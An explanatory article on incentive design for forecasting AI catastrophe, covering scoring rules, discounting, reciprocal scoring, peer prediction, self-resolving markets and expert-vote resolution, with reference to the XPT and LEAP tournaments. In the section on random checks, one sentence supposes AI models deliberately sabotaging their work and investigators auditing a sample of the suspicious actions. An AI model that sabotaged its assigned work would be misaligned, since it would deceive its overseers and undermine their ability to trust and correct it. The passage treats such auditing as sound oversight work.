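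More effort might not have produced agreement. In a later FRI project on AI risk alone, 22 people had eight weeks, structured video calls and access to outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant about 30. The two sides hardly converged, but FRI had picked these people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

How the experts were selected is a more serious concern. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. One commenter suspected that experts who agree to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments for high risk. They proposed inviting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. Karger accepts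 that the experts were a "convenience sample" and would prefer to start from a defined list of people, as AI Impacts does.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the XPT report in 2024. It later used an AI model to compare the report with the version published in a journal. According to that comparison, FRI had made some changes the reviewers might have prompted but had left out several major ones, including further statistical inference. The Unjournal noted that the reviewers or the model could be mistaken. The original report did give 95% confidence intervals for its medians. For extinction from any cause, the upper bound was about twice the lower bound for superforecasters and about three times the lower bound for domain experts. Those intervals show how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people, but they don't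 correct for inviting the wrong people.

Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. For a study of nuclear risk, FRI decided to survey about 100 experts instead of keeping them together for four months.

### Prizes that arrive too late

A prize of $100 in the year 2100 is 74 years away. At 5% interest a year, it is worth

$100 / 1.05⁷⁴ ≈ $2.70

today. The reward for careful thought is much smaller than that. Suppose the prize is $100 × (1 − Brier score), and someone who believes the risk of extinction is 3% carelessly reports 0.38%. Even if someone could pay the prize after either outcome, the expected loss is $100 × (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 7 cents in 2100. That is a fifth of a cent today.

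Discounting shrinks every payment by the same factor, so it does not by itself make dishonesty profitable, but it leaves forecasters little reason to think carefully. An organiser can invest the prize money so that $100 set aside now becomes about $3,700 in 2100. But most of the winners will be dead by then, and the careless forecaster's expected loss is still only 7 cents in today's money. The XPT's dates were more practical. At the same interest rate, the value in 2022 of $100 was $91 if it was due in 2024 and $68 if it was due in 2030.

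### Payments that depend on the answer

Incentives become dishonest when a payment is worth more after one outcome than after the other. Let a be the value of a dollar to the forecaster if the answer is Yes, and b its value if the answer is No. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects

a p [1 − (1 − q)²] + b (1 − p)(1 − q²).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best report:

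q/(1 − q) = (a/b) × p/(1 − p).

The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by multiplying their true odds by a/b, and the same is true under the logarithmic score. Reporting their true odds is best only if a and b are equal.

For extinction, a = 0 because nobody is left to spend the money. The expected payment is then b(1 − p)(1 − q²), which falls as q rises, so the best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and one who puts it at one in a million would both maximise their expected payment by reporting zero, and the organiser would see complete agreement that there was no danger. The same problem would affect even the XPT's question about extinction by 2030, if FRI pays for that answer by outcome.

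Forecasters have much less incentive to understate the risk of catastrophes that most people survive. If a disaster kills 10% of humanity, a forecaster has roughly a 90% chance of being alive to collect the reward, so someone who believes the risk is 10% maximizes their expected reward by reporting 9.1%. If the disaster also halves the value of money, the best report drops to 4.8%.

Delay can push the report the other way. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue certain technology companies by 2025. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No could only come in five years, when they probably wouldn't care. Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening next year and will otherwise never happen. If they are paid next year for a Yes and in 2100 for a No, discounting at 5% makes the earlier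 payment worth about 35 times as much as an equal later one (a/b is about 35), and their best report is 26%. Adding interest to late payments would remove this distortion, provided the forecaster expects to live long enough to receive them.

### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on human extinction has to pay the pessimist in advance, because the money would be useless afterward. In 2017 Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

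Suppose the pessimist receives A now and must repay B after T years if the world survives. At an interest rate of r, the bet favours the pessimist when

p > 1 − A(1 + r)ᵀ/B.

For Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, T is 13 years. At an interest rate 2% above inflation, the bet is good for Yudkowsky if the chance of extinction is more than 35%. At 5% above inflation, the chance only has to be more than 6%. To infer a probability from the terms, you therefore have to know what interest rate they had in mind.

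Over longer periods, interest affects the fair repayment far more than small risks do. A 3% chance of extinction by 2100 would raise the repayment on $100 from about $3,700 to $3,800, the same effect as adding 0.04 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. Such a bet cannot distinguish 3% from 0.38%. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist, or the pessimist's heirs, to repay the money. Requiring a deposit as security would defeat the purpose, because the pessimist could not spend the money while it was still useful. These bets work best for large probabilities in the next decade or so, and as a test of whether someone means what they say.

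The other way to pay forecasters soon enough is to reward something the organiser can observe now, such as how accurately they predict other people's forecasts.

### Questions that only a Yes can close early

A question about whether something will happen by a certain date can close early only if the answer is Yes. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open and several other platforms handled this badly, because they averaged each person's Brier scores over only the days the question was open. Forecasts from the first two weeks of a year-long question determine the whole score if the question closes with a Yes at that point, but only 2/52 of the score if it stays open all year.

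In the formula above, this makes a/b equal to 26. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and cannot happen after that. A forecaster who reports x until then and zero afterwards has an expected penalty of

0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x²,

which is lowest at x = 74%. Sempere and Lawsen also consider a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question. They give the best report as 99.86%, but the correct figure is 88%. If a question ran from 2026 to 2100, someone who thought a catastrophe had a 0.1% chance of happening in the first year, and no chance later, should report 6.9% for that year.

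Forecasters can respond to the flaw without understanding it, because those who happen to start high will rise in the rankings and others may learn from their scores. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, on which the consensus started out too high. Good Judgment, the company behind the platform, told them it already knew about the problem. The company had raised it during IARPA's tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. The flaw can affect who gets the label "superforecaster", because the company recruits from the platform's top 2%. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect on the original results was small, and the company's superforecasters now work on a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

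The fix is to divide the total score by the question's planned length instead of its actual length. A question that closes a tenth of the way through then counts for a tenth as much. Metaculus does this, although new users are often surprised to get so few points for a correct early forecast.

Most questions get easier as the date approaches, so people who start late can also get a better average score than those who forecast from the beginning. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) propose a time-weighted Brier score that counts later errors more heavily, on the grounds that mistakes are less excusable when the evidence is better. They prove that the score is strictly proper and test it on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. By this measure, the training and teamwork that earlier research had credited with improving forecasts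 may not have helped.

Schuler and colleagues recommend the version whose weights rise linearly, partly because superforecasters do best on it. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the superforecasters were identified using the older scores. The weights also suit short questions better than long ones. The time-weighted score would give a forecast about 2100 more weight if it were made in 2099 than in 2026, although only the 2026 forecast could help with a decision about AI today. An organiser with century-long questions would do better to treat each year's forecasts as a separate contest.

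### Contests with one winner

Even a perfect scoring rule fails to reward honesty if only the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and whose only rival will report 90%. If the forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95%, they win if it does happen, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%.

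The incentive to win pushes forecasts of rare catastrophes towards zero. A forecaster might believe a survivable AI disaster has a 3% chance of happening, while their rival reports 0.38%. If the forecaster reports 3%, they beat the rival only if the disaster happens, so by their own estimate they have a 3% chance of winning. Reporting 0.3% raises that to 97%, because they then win if the disaster doesn't happen. The rival has the same reason to report an even lower number.

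People do respond to such incentives. In 2017 the winner of an annual contest to predict US college basketball games said the winning entry combined a model of the games with a model of what competitors would probably submit. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knows every true probability distribution and competes against 30 others on five questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the answers. In their simulations, the advantage from distorting a single answer became much smaller after about ten questions.

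Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty the uniquely best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each person's chance of winning on one question is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

The forecasters' chances of winning the lottery add up to 100%. Each person's chance rises in proportion to their own proper score, so an honest report gives them the best chance of winning. If the score is 1 minus the Brier score, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 95%. This advantage is only about one percentage point, so luck largely decides a lottery on a single question.

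Their second mechanism holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. The mechanism guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's forecast on another. AI questions often violate this condition because a single surprising model can affect many of them. Organizers of an AI tournament could avoid the problem by paying every participant according to their own score, if the budget allows, and by not giving the top few a title worth more than the money.

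### Choosing between scenarios, panels and tournaments

Scenario planning, expert panels and tournaments differ most in what people can check afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the XPT's short-run forecasts with what happened. Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored this way, but even the XPT's short-run results cannot establish how likely extinction is by 2100.

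| | Scenario planning | Structured expert panel | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Produces** | A few detailed futures, often without probabilities | Specialists' probabilities, with their reasons | Many people's probabilities and a ranking by accuracy |
| **Can be checked** | Whether each story is consistent and its early signs appear | Experts' accuracy on test questions, if the organiser includes them | Accuracy on every question that resolves |
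| **Cost** | Mostly staff time and workshops | A few hours from each expert, plus a facilitator or analyst | Months of many people's time, plus prizes and question writing |
| **Typical failure** | Readers mistake a vivid story for a likely one | Readers mistake agreement for accuracy | Participants drop out or play for the prize, and distant questions go unscored |
| **Suits** | Testing a plan against very different futures | A decision that needs specialists' estimates soon | Repeated decisions about events in the next few years |

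The XPT was relatively expensive. If all 169 people had finished and received between $2,000 and $10,000 each, payments to participants alone would have totaled about $340,000 to $1.7 million. For that money, the tournament produces a record of who was right on questions that resolve by 2030, but for 2100 it is closer to a large expert panel, with unusually thorough explanations and no payment for accurate probabilities. The explanations may be more useful to officials than the probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that officials find it hard to act on a number from strangers without knowing the reasons for it.

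A government deciding whether to require a safeguard on powerful AI models could start with scenarios, to help it find out which kinds of accident or attack the safeguard might prevent. A panel could then estimate, within a few weeks, how likely those events are with and without it. A tournament would be worth the expense if the government planned to review the rule every year, because it could then give more weight to the forecasters who had been most accurate about the previous year.

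## Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Several schemes score forecasters against each other's answers instead of the outcome, so the organiser can pay them within days. But forecasters may then report what they think others believe instead of what they believe themselves.

### Replacing the outcome with other people's forecasts

The simplest scheme rewards two people for giving the same answer. A computer game from 2004 used it to label pictures, awarding points when two strangers typed the same word for an image. Lehmann imagines a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. The partner probably won't know the species, so the player should type "lynx" and leave out "Iberian".

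Proper proxy scoring rules, which Jens Witkowski and co-authors proposed in 2017, replace the single partner with a combined forecast, such as the group's average. The organiser takes an ordinary proper scoring rule and puts the combined forecast z where the outcome would go. With the Brier score, someone who reports q expects a penalty of

E[(q − z)²] = (q − E[z])² + Var(z).

The forecaster can't change the variance of z, so the best report is E[z], the value they expect the combined forecast to have on average. Honesty is therefore best only for people who expect the group's forecast to match their own belief on average. That expectation is reasonable for someone who thinks the group knows more than they do and has no idea in which direction it will differ, but not for someone who already knows that the group disagrees with them. Lehmann writes that Witkowski and co-authors accept that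 their rules do not guarantee honesty in theory.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring is a version of this idea for forecasters with good track records:

1. The organiser randomly divides the forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
2. Members of each team research the question, share what they find and submit individual forecasts.
3. The organiser calculates each team's median.
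4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

The argument for honesty is that the other team is accurate and trying hard, so forecasters can best predict its answer by working out the right one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the stable Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

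Other answers can also be equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. To rule out the equilibria that take less work, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know someone does, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too.

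The last assumption is doubtful for AI, since the two sides in the XPT still disagreed after four months of discussion. Forecasters in a new tournament could also look up the XPT's medians, which would give them an easy number to agree on.

Karger and colleagues also offer a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If θ is the true value, f the person's forecast and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts, the person wants to minimise

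a(f − θ)² + b(f − f̄)² + the cost of effort,

where a is how much they care about the truth and b is the size of the prize. Their best forecast is

f = (a E[θ] + b E[f̄]) / (a + b).

In the model, each forecaster's only information is one unbiased estimate of θ, which is more precise if they work harder. They therefore expect both the truth and the average forecast to equal that estimate, and they report it. A larger prize gives them more reason to work hard. The result depends on forecasters having no shared initial belief about θ and no knowledge of what the others think.

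### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in June 2021, using questions that would resolve within a month. They asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast what ten quantities, such as the oil price and the temperature in Sydney, would be on 30 June. For each quantity, participants gave the values they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

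In one group, the five people with the best Brier-style scores won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose answers came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery for the same prizes. Seventeen superforecasters also took part. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

| Group | People | Median error of middle forecasts | Median error of all five values | Median time |
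|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring beat the lottery on middle forecasts (p = 0.001) and did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40). The two may not be equally good, though, because with standard errors of 0.05 in each group, scoring on outcomes could plausibly be better by 0.15, most of its 0.19 advantage over the lottery. Scoring on outcomes was significantly better than reciprocal scoring on all five values together, but that measure adds up each value's squared distance from the outcome, so it favours people who give very narrow ranges.

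The experiment was also a weak test of whether people would report honestly. The instructions told people in the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate, and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Participants had little reason to think they knew better than the panel about oil prices or Sydney's weather. As Lehmann points out, the experiment also had participants predict a separate panel's forecasts instead of having two groups predict each other's.

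The second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier contests. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, with and without various policies. Nobody could score most of these forecasts, because the government was not going to adopt the policies. The teams still ranked the 13 policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to make almost no difference that year.

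Some of the ranking fits later research. The teams expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to have little effect, and a study of European regions also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. The evidence for stay-at-home orders has been weaker, though the teams considered a stricter version than most US states adopted.

The forecasts of total deaths, which people could check, were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but deaths had passed 300,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring cannot correct an error that both teams share. A forecaster who had expected 317,000 deaths in 2021 would have earned less than one who expected 110,000.

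### When a forecaster expects the other group to be wrong

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and expects the other group's median to be 3%. The prize is $100 × (1 − (q − m)²), where q is the report and m is the other group's median. If the forecaster is right about the median, an answer of 20% earns

$100 × (1 − 0.17²) = $97.11,

while an answer of 3% earns the full $100. The forecaster maximises the reward by hiding the belief that the organiser wanted to know.

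Caring about the truth helps only partly. In Karger and colleagues' model, this forecaster would report 11.5% if they cared equally about the truth and the prize, and 6.4% if they cared four times as much about the prize. An organiser who saw 6.4% could not tell whether the forecaster believed it or had adjusted it to win the prize.

This happened to some extent even in the COVID-19 study. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, and on average they put the difference at 15%. Four of the 19 had thought the other team might be biased, and 7 had treated their own team's median, even if inaccurate, as a good guide to the other team's. People forecasting AI probably have a stronger incentive to misreport, because they disagree more and know it.

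Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from people with strong track records. This may persuade someone with no firm view, but not someone who has studied the question, still believes the probability is 20%, and knows that superforecasters gave far lower estimates. That person will predict a low median whether or not the superforecasters are right.

In a 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues propose a better approach called "shadowing", which pairs every long-run question with a second question asking forecasters to predict the other team's median. A forecaster who believes 20% but expects a median of 3% can report both numbers without penalty. The XPT used this method but paid only for the second answer, so participants had no financial reason to lie about their own belief or to think carefully about why it differed from the group's.

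The organiser can also choose a better reference group. If our forecaster knows the XPT medians for extinction from AI and expects them to hold, the best prediction is 0.38% when the reference group is superforecasters and 3% when it is AI experts. With only one question, the choice of group largely determines the answer. To choose well, the organiser needs to know who is most accurate about AI over several decades, but track records on questions lasting a year or less are only indirect evidence of that.

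### How private knowledge gets lost

Honest forecasters can face the same problem even if nobody is biased. Suppose everyone starts out believing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%. Each forecaster then privately examines a different piece of evidence. It looks alarming with 80% probability if a catastrophe is coming, and with 10% probability if it is not. By Bayes' rule, someone whose evidence is alarming should believe

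(0.03 × 0.8) / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 19.8%,

and someone whose evidence is reassuring should believe 0.7%.

An alarmed forecaster knows that most others probably saw something reassuring. Even if they all report honestly, the forecaster expects their average to be only 5.3%, and should report that. If everyone reasons this way, an alarmed forecaster expects an average of 3.3% and reports that. Further rounds of the same reasoning bring every report back to 3%, and the organiser learns nothing from the forecasters' evidence. In general, paying people to agree can extract common knowledge at best, a result that Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved in 2014 and Lehmann describes.

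The solution is to score forecasters against someone who has seen more evidence. The table shows what the alarmed forecaster expects from an honest reference forecaster who has not seen their report.

| Independent pieces of evidence the reference forecaster has seen | Expected forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 16.6% |
| 10 | 19.4% |

A reference forecaster with enough evidence is nearly as good a target as the outcome, so the members of a reciprocal-scoring team should share what they know. Adding people doesn't help if they keep their evidence to themselves or have all read the same reports.

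Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Anyone who finds it can share it with the team, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. But an employee of an AI company may know about unpublished results that outsiders have almost no chance of finding. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the whole team will miss them 95% of the time.

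### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predict. Each participant chooses an answer from a list and estimates what share of the panel will choose each one. If x_k is the share that chooses answer k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, a participant who chooses k and predicts the shares y_j scores

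ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j).

The first part is positive if more people gave the participant's answer than the panel predicted. The second part is at most zero, and equals zero only when the participant predicts every share exactly.

This works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. In the example above, an alarmed forecaster expects 24% of the others to be alarmed, while a reassured one expects 10%. The alarmed forecaster therefore thinks the panel as a whole will underestimate how many people are alarmed. On a large, honest panel, the alarmed forecaster expects the first part of the score to be 0.17 for an honest answer and −0.25 for a false one. A reassured forecaster expects 0.01 and −0.12. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium for both, even though one of them holds a minority view that a simple reward for agreement would suppress.

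Prelec's proof assumes a very large panel whose members start from the same beliefs and interpret evidence the same way. Other equilibria exist, but none has a higher expected score on the first part. Participants choose from categories, so an organiser who wants probabilities has to divide the probability scale into ranges.

This method also has a problem when forecasters already know how the panel will split. If everyone expects 20% of the panel to choose "above 10%", and 20% do, the first part of their score is ln(0.2/0.2) = 0. It is also zero for the other 80%, so honest and false answers earn the same. The published results of earlier AI surveys bring panels closer to this situation.

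### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 for settings such as product reviews. Participants report only what they observed, and the organiser does the rest of the calculation. In the same example, a report of "alarming" leads the organiser to predict a 24% chance that a second person will also report "alarming", and a report of "reassuring" leads to a prediction of 10%. The organiser then scores that prediction against what the second person actually reports:

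score = ln P(second person's report | first person's report).

If the second person is honest, an alarmed participant expects −0.55 for reporting the truth and −0.62 for lying. Honesty is again an equilibrium. But if everyone always reports "reassuring", they all score −0.11, higher than either group can expect from honesty.

The organiser must also know the participants' starting beliefs and how reliable their evidence is. That may be possible for a product with thousands of reviews. For an AI catastrophe, the organiser would need to know the 3%, 80% and 10% figures in advance, and forecasters disagree about numbers like these.

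### Markets that resolve themselves

A prediction market normally pays traders when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, pay them according to the market's own final forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k participants receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives

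r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)),

where q is the participant's forecast, q₀ is the one before it and r is the final forecast. Suppose someone raises the forecast from 3% to 20%. They gain 0.12 if the market closes at 15% and lose 0.13 if it closes at 3%. They break even at 9.2%.

The final participant has seen all the earlier forecasts, so dissenters can influence the forecast that will determine their score, but they can also abuse this influence. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a participant's private evidence would make an honest forecast either 49% or 99%, and the next person has very weak evidence. If the first person believes 49% but reports 99%, the next person trusts the report and also reports about 99%. When the next person's forecast determines the score, the first person gets −0.055 for lying and −0.693 for telling the truth, because agreeing on a confident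 forecast scores higher than agreeing on an uncertain one.

The solution is to let enough people with evidence of their own forecast after the liar. Srinivasan and colleagues limit how far a participant's expectation of the final forecast can differ from their own belief:

gap ≤ ¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × cᵏ.

Here η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, given either outcome. The Bhattacharyya coefficient c measures how similar the evidence is under the two outcomes, from 0 for evidence that settles the question to 1 for useless evidence. In the earlier example, η is 0.1 and c is 0.71, so k = 16 guarantees a gap of less than one percentage point. If the evidence looks alarming 55% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 45% when it isn't, the same guarantee requires about 460 later participants, almost three times the number who took part in the XPT.

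Under their assumptions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when k is large enough:

- Participants are rational, care only about their average earnings and know this about each other.
- They all start from the same beliefs, and know that they do.
- Different pieces of evidence lead a participant to different forecasts.
- The participants' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed.
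- Everyone has some useful evidence, and nobody's is overwhelming.

The independence assumption is especially doubtful for AI catastrophes, because forecasters rely on many of the same arguments and reports. The market also has an equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same number, but then nobody after the first participant earns anything from the scoring formula. If the organiser scores each person against someone a fixed, even number of places later, there is a worse equilibrium in which participants alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. This is one reason to score everyone against the same final forecast.

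Srinivasan and colleagues present the design as theory and call for experiments. In practice, its weak point may be the last few participants, because their answers determine everyone else's pay but they receive a flat fee however carefully they think. The organiser could put trusted forecasters in those last positions and average several of their answers.

### Checking only some of the answers

If finding the truth is expensive but possible, the organiser can check a random sample of the questions. Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether ten scientific studies would replicate, when researchers can repeat only one. If each study has a 10% chance of selection, making the prize ten times larger restores the full incentive on every question. Forecasters then do best by answering honestly, whatever the others do, and they don't need to share the same starting beliefs.

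Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that checking some answers at random and paying a flat amount for the rest works better than combining checks with many forms of peer prediction. An AI company could use random checks to estimate how many of 200 suspicious actions by its models were deliberate sabotage. Staff would give a probability for each action, and investigators would examine ten at random. Random checks do not work for a question about extinction by 2100, because forecasters know that nobody can check the answer in time to pay them. Mixing that question with others about next year's AI benchmarks does not help, because forecasters can tell which ones will resolve.

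### Do people who predict others also predict events?

Even a scheme that doesn't guarantee honesty could help identify good forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures of forecasting skill. It groups them into five categories, listed roughly from most to least strongly related to skill: past accuracy, "intersubjective" measures (which compare a person's forecasts with other people's), behaviour such as frequent updating, psychological tests, and expertise.

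This evidence is useful to organisers who can't wait for outcomes, but it measures how close forecasters' own answers are to the consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein leave out methods that ask people to predict others' answers separately, and in the XPT, intersubjective accuracy meant the accuracy of such predictions. Someone who believes the probability is 20% and correctly predicts a group median of 3% would score badly on closeness to the consensus but perfectly on predicting others' answers.

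Closeness to the consensus indicates accuracy when individual errors cancel out. If 100 people make independent errors of about 10 percentage points, their average will be off by about 1 point, so distance from the average is nearly the same as distance from the truth. If they all share an error of 17 points, the person closest to the consensus may be among the least accurate. Most past tournament questions were about events in the following year, so they provide little evidence about shared errors in forecasts several decades ahead.

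The experiments on incentives are encouraging but few. Lehmann reports that Pavel Atanasov and co-authors found in 2025 that proxy scoring made forecasts of low-probability events more accurate than no incentive did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. In a 2018 study of 167 people, participants who tried to match each other's guesses about films' opening box office did better than chance. They were much more accurate when scored on actual revenue, but the films were different and may have been easier to predict. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that organisations should not adopt them yet, partly because participants cannot respond to incentives they don't understand. Reciprocal scoring has an advantage here over the Bayesian truth serum because an organiser can explain it in one sentence.

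### Why the best predictors of others gave lower risks

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. If people who are better at predicting others' views also tend to be better at predicting events, this suggests that the lower estimates are more accurate.

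Some evidence supports that explanation. Hadshar reports that participants' accuracy about each other correlated with their accuracy on short-range questions, but adds that it is unclear whether this holds for long-range questions. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters gave lower risks than experts, so they should have been more accurate on these questions if lower estimates were a sign of general skill. This evidence is indirect, because it compares superforecasters with experts instead of good predictors of other people with bad ones.

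The pattern could also arise without any difference in skill. People often assume that others share their views, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Suppose a sceptic who gives AI extinction a 0.4% chance and a worried participant who gives it 20% both predict that everyone agrees with them. Both make the same mistake, but the sceptic looks much better at understanding other people. Compared with the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI experts, the sceptic is off by 0.02 and 2.6 percentage points, and the worried participant by about 20 and 17.

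Karger and colleagues report in their published account of the tournament that participants who were strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The false-consensus effect would produce this result, but so would simply being a poor judge of both people and risks, so the finding does not rule out poor judgment. But the false-consensus effect could explain why the pattern covers every source of risk, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics.

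Familiarity may have contributed too. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters before they met the experts, so they had more chances to learn the views of a large group that gave low risk estimates. Comparing good and bad predictors within each group would reduce this problem.

A fairer test would ask each side to predict only the other. If the sceptics' median is 0.4% and the worried group's is 20%, people who assume the other side agrees with them will be wrong by a factor of 50 in either direction. Anyone who does much better has learned something about the other side's reasoning. Karger and colleagues describe a similar proposal for forecasts about China, in which people predict the answers of four schools of thought. If the people who did best on such a test still gave lower risks than others on their own side, the false-consensus effect would be a much less likely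 explanation. The XPT's finding alone is weak evidence that the risk is low.

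## Letting a later expert vote decide the outcome

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasters' answers with what another group believes now. An organiser can instead ask forecasters to predict how an expert panel will vote on a set date, after most of the evidence has arrived. "How fast will AI progress by 2030?" has no agreed answer, but the organiser can settle "What will the panel say in December 2030?" by counting the votes.

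### How the vote works

LEAP's question about the three scenarios for 2030 uses this method. Panellists predict what share of the panel will choose each scenario as the best match when FRI holds the vote in December 2030. Murphy and colleagues classify this as a question with a "ground truth", which is correct in the sense that the vote count will be a fact even if the panel's judgement is wrong.

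Other LEAP questions also depend on votes. In the first round, panellists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The resulting list included made-up information and a lack of long-term memory. In the second round, panellists forecast what percentage of the expert panel will agree, at the end of 2030, that each item is a serious limitation. The division of opinion is useful to know because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as serious.

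A vote can also settle just one vague term in a question. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI's help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that its part of the solution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced that part without AI.

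LEAP uses the panel differently when official statistics are missing. Panellists will then estimate the missing number on the resolution date. Later data might show that their estimate was wrong, but no later data can overturn the vote on the scenarios.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Someone answering the scenario question could have any of three quantities in mind:

- the probability that progress will be rapid;
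- the probability that the panel will say it was rapid, meaning that more members choose "rapid" than any other answer;
- the share of the panel that will choose "rapid".

The first two differ if the panel can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of saying "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of saying so if it isn't. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

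0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

About 15 of those 36 percentage points come from futures in which the panel is wrong. If the panel had a 10% chance of error in either direction, the total would be 28%. The two probabilities are equal if the panel is always right or if its errors cancel out. Here, a 3% chance of wrongly saying "rapid" would offset a 10% chance of missing rapid progress.

The share of votes also depends on how divided the panel is. LEAP scores estimates of this kind by squared error, so the best answer is the average result the forecaster expects:

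best answer = Σ (probability of each possible world) × (share of votes in that world).

In an example with a panel of 57 people, the same forecaster expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. The best answer is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 votes, or 37% of the panel. The majority is always right in this example, so the first two quantities are both 23%, but the third is much higher.

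The forecaster expects the count to be either 49 or 13, and 21 is the best answer only because squared error penalises large misses so heavily. If the penalty were the plain distance between answer and result, the best answer would be the median, 13 votes. That would be true whether the forecaster gave rapid progress a 5% or a 45% chance, so the organiser would learn almost nothing about that belief.

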